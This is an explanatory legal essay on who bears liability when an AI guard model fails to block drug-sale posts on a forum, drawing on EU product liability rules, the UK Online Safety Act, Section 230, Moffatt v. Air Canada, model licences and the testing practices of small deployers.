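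The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026" and left the old rules in place for products marketed before that day, so neither set of rules covered products marketed on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Product Law Perspective (2026) still gives the uncorrected date, but correctly notes that a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

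The law treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. In the recitals, which explain the articles, the European Parliament and Council say that AI providers should count as manufacturers, but that information is not a product. A guard model is therefore probably a product, while a policy document on its own probably isn't.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A guard model that screens for drug sales is arguably such a product. One missed sale would hardly prove a defect, since no classifier catches everything, but a fall from 186 blocked posts to 92 is much stronger evidence. The dealer's role wouldn't reduce the provider's liability to the injured person, because a manufacturer remains fully liable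 even when a third party contributes to the damage.

It might blame the forum's edit instead. Under the European Parliament and Council text, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and markets it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and either increases the risk or changes the hazard.

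Most policy edits probably don't meet this test, because the provider sells the model as something customers can edit. Even a substantial edit may remain within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications the manufacturer authorises or consents to. In that case, the provider couldn't escape liability by proving the defect arose after the sale. A provider that advertises unlimited editing could therefore be responsible for more than it expects, though courts haven't yet interpreted these provisions.

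The provider has another possible defence if the forum offers its members an app with the guard model as a component. A component's manufacturer isn't liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The forum's policy is arguably part of the app's design. But if human readers agree that the policy forbids the sales, this defence should fail, because the design didn't cause the model to allow them.

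The new rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and some lost data. They don't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A member who loses income because the forum wrongly suspends their account would have to rely on other law.

Records matter in these cases because a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The European Parliament and Council add that claimants shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The provider can rebut a presumption, but may have little evidence to do so without the old model or its logs.

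### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also puts the main duties on the platform. Its illegal-content duties have applied since March 2025, and offering to supply a controlled drug is one of the offences that platforms must prioritise. Platforms need proportionate systems to prevent users from encountering such offers and to remove them quickly. They must also have clear terms, apply them consistently and provide a way to complain.

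Under the Act, a platform must assess the risk before making a significant change to its design or operation, and keep a written record of the assessment. A policy edit that widens an exception to the ban on drug sales might count as a significant change, particularly on a forum about drugs, but correcting a comma would not. Small platforms have no general exemption, although what is proportionate depends on a platform's size and capacity. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

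American law protects the forum much more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a man had died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he met through an online forum. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the forum's owner. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, so it wouldn't help an owner who knowingly took part in the sales.

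Section 230 also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith and those who supply the technical means to restrict it. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the same court applied the second protection to a maker of security software that had blocked another company's program. A guard-model provider could make a similar argument if sued for blocking too much. The argument fits a missed drug sale less well, because the complaint there is that the tool failed to restrict anything.

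Claimants may avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, because the claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. Claimants might sue over a badly tested guard model on the same grounds, although the harm would still come from a user's post. Section 230 also gives a company less protection for what its own chatbot writes, because it covers information from "another" source.

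### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian dispute shows how a deployer can be held responsible for its chatbot's answers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to its answer, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer.

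In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada case resembles one in which a guard model lets through a chatbot's promise of a discount when the company's policy bans discounts. It is less like the forum's case, where the harmful words came from a dealer. The decision doesn't address how to divide responsibility between a policy's author and a model's supplier. No supplier took part, and Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so nobody established why the answer was wrong. The airline also relied on its contract terms without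 producing them, so the case didn't test whether a disclaimer would have worked.

The Moffatt decision also has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and suggests that courts could reach the same result without a new theory of AI.

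### Contracts and open licences

Suppliers usually use their terms to pass risk to customers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers no warranties and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licences, which cover Llama Guard, also require users to compensate Meta for third-party claims arising from their use of the model. A forum that downloads either model therefore takes on most of the contractual risk, but gets a free model that it can keep and test.

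A paid service may offer support and some warranties, but commercial contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the forum pays €100 a month and has to pay an injured member €50,000. Even if the guard model caused the whole failure, this cap would limit the forum's contractual claim against the supplier to €1,200.

The new EU rules, set out in a European Parliament and Council text, bar contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so the supplier can't use such a clause against the injured member. Where several companies are liable, the member can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the others. Contracts therefore mostly affect how the companies share the cost.

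The new rules don't apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer isn't. It's less clear how this exception applies when an AI company gives away a model but makes money from related services.

A customer with bargaining power could ask for terms such as notice of updates, access to the previous version for 90 days and a list of known weaknesses. These would be more useful than a higher cap because they would make another failure less likely and help the two companies find the cause if one occurred.

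### Author, supplier or both

The simplest approach would hold the policy's author responsible. The forum knows its members and chose the new exception, and a provider with thousands of customers can't read every edit. This approach would encourage customers to draft carefully. But it would also hold them responsible when a model misapplies a clear rule, an error they can't predict from the text or fix. SafePyramid's results suggest that such errors are common in policies with many exceptions.

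Making the supplier responsible has the opposite strengths. The supplier can retrain the model, which helps every customer, and spread the cost of rare accidents across all of them. But it would also be liable for failures caused by customers' careless policies, and would probably respond by restricting edits or charging more. The forum might then be unable to allow dosage warnings because another customer wrote a bad exception.

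It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could reasonably have tested and controlled. The provider would be responsible for misreadings of clear text, unannounced updates and weaknesses it knew about but didn't disclose. The forum would be responsible for ambiguous drafting, the thresholds it chose and edits it released without checks. Each party's responsibility includes problems it could have tested for but didn't, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not testing.

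In the replay example, the forum should bear some responsibility because it left two clauses in conflict, and a test on Monday would have shown 17 extra missed sales. The larger drop came on Wednesday. The forum could have tested its policy before switching if the provider had announced the update and kept the old model available. If the provider gave no notice, the forum couldn't do this, and the provider should bear most of the responsibility for that drop.

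A disclosed weakness should also shift some responsibility to the customer. Musubi warns users of PolicyLM-1B not to rely on single-rule edits, so a forum that ignored the warning would have a weaker complaint. But a warning can't fully excuse the vendor. The European Parliament and Council state that warnings aren't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and the injured forum member never read the documentation.

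The main weakness of this approach is its reliance on an investigation. The member in hospital can't run a replay or assemble a panel, and shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue about an exception. It would be better to let injured people claim from whichever company the law makes liable, and let the companies divide the cost afterwards. The EU's product liability rules do this among manufacturers, but a forum that only uses a guard model may not count as a manufacturer.

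### Edits that no person wrote

A policy optimiser like Zentropi's can write a faulty exception into a policy. The deployer should normally still be responsible for adopting it, just as it would be for a clause that a consultant drafted. But if the same company supplies the optimiser and the guard model, its products may have both written the exception and misapplied it. That company should then bear more of the responsibility, especially if it advertised the optimiser as safe to run without review.

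Human approval means little if the tool proposes 40 edits a week and a moderator accepts them all. Sidney, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), calls the gradual transfer of practical decisions to AI systems or outside companies "authority drift". Sidney argues that meaningful control requires a person in the process who has relevant information and the power to intervene. For policy edits, that could mean showing the moderator which posts' verdicts would change and letting them reject the edit or restore an earlier version.

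The forum should also record the optimiser's version, the labels it worked from and its results on posts it hadn't seen. Without these, an investigator may find the faulty sentence but not the reason for it. If the optimiser changes the rules every night, the forum will struggle to keep its published terms up to date, as the DSA requires.

### Customers too small to test

A forum run by three volunteers can't build a large test set, but it can run 60 varied offers to sell drugs through the model after each edit. If the model blocks them all, the true miss rate for similar posts is probably below 5%. Collecting the posts might take an afternoon, and running them takes minutes. This test would almost certainly have exposed the failure in the replay example, where more than half of the offers got through, if the forum had also run it after Wednesday's update.

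Small customers still can't find rare failures or negotiate over updates. A supplier that markets a guard model to them can predict this, so it should do more of the testing. It could offer tested policy templates, or let each customer save a set of posts that the system reclassifies after every edit or update. The customer would still have to decide its rules, but it wouldn't need an engineer to discover that a rule had stopped working.

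On liability, EU law helps small software companies more than small customers. Under the European Parliament and Council text, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into a product can agree with that company not to try to recover compensation from it. No matching provision protects a small forum that buys from a large supplier.

The hardest case is a volunteer forum that uses a free model supplied outside any commercial activity. The new product rules wouldn't cover the model, and the forum might have no money to pay a claim under other law. The injured member might then have a claim only against a dealer nobody can identify. EU countries can choose whether to compensate people through national schemes when nobody is liable under the product rules.
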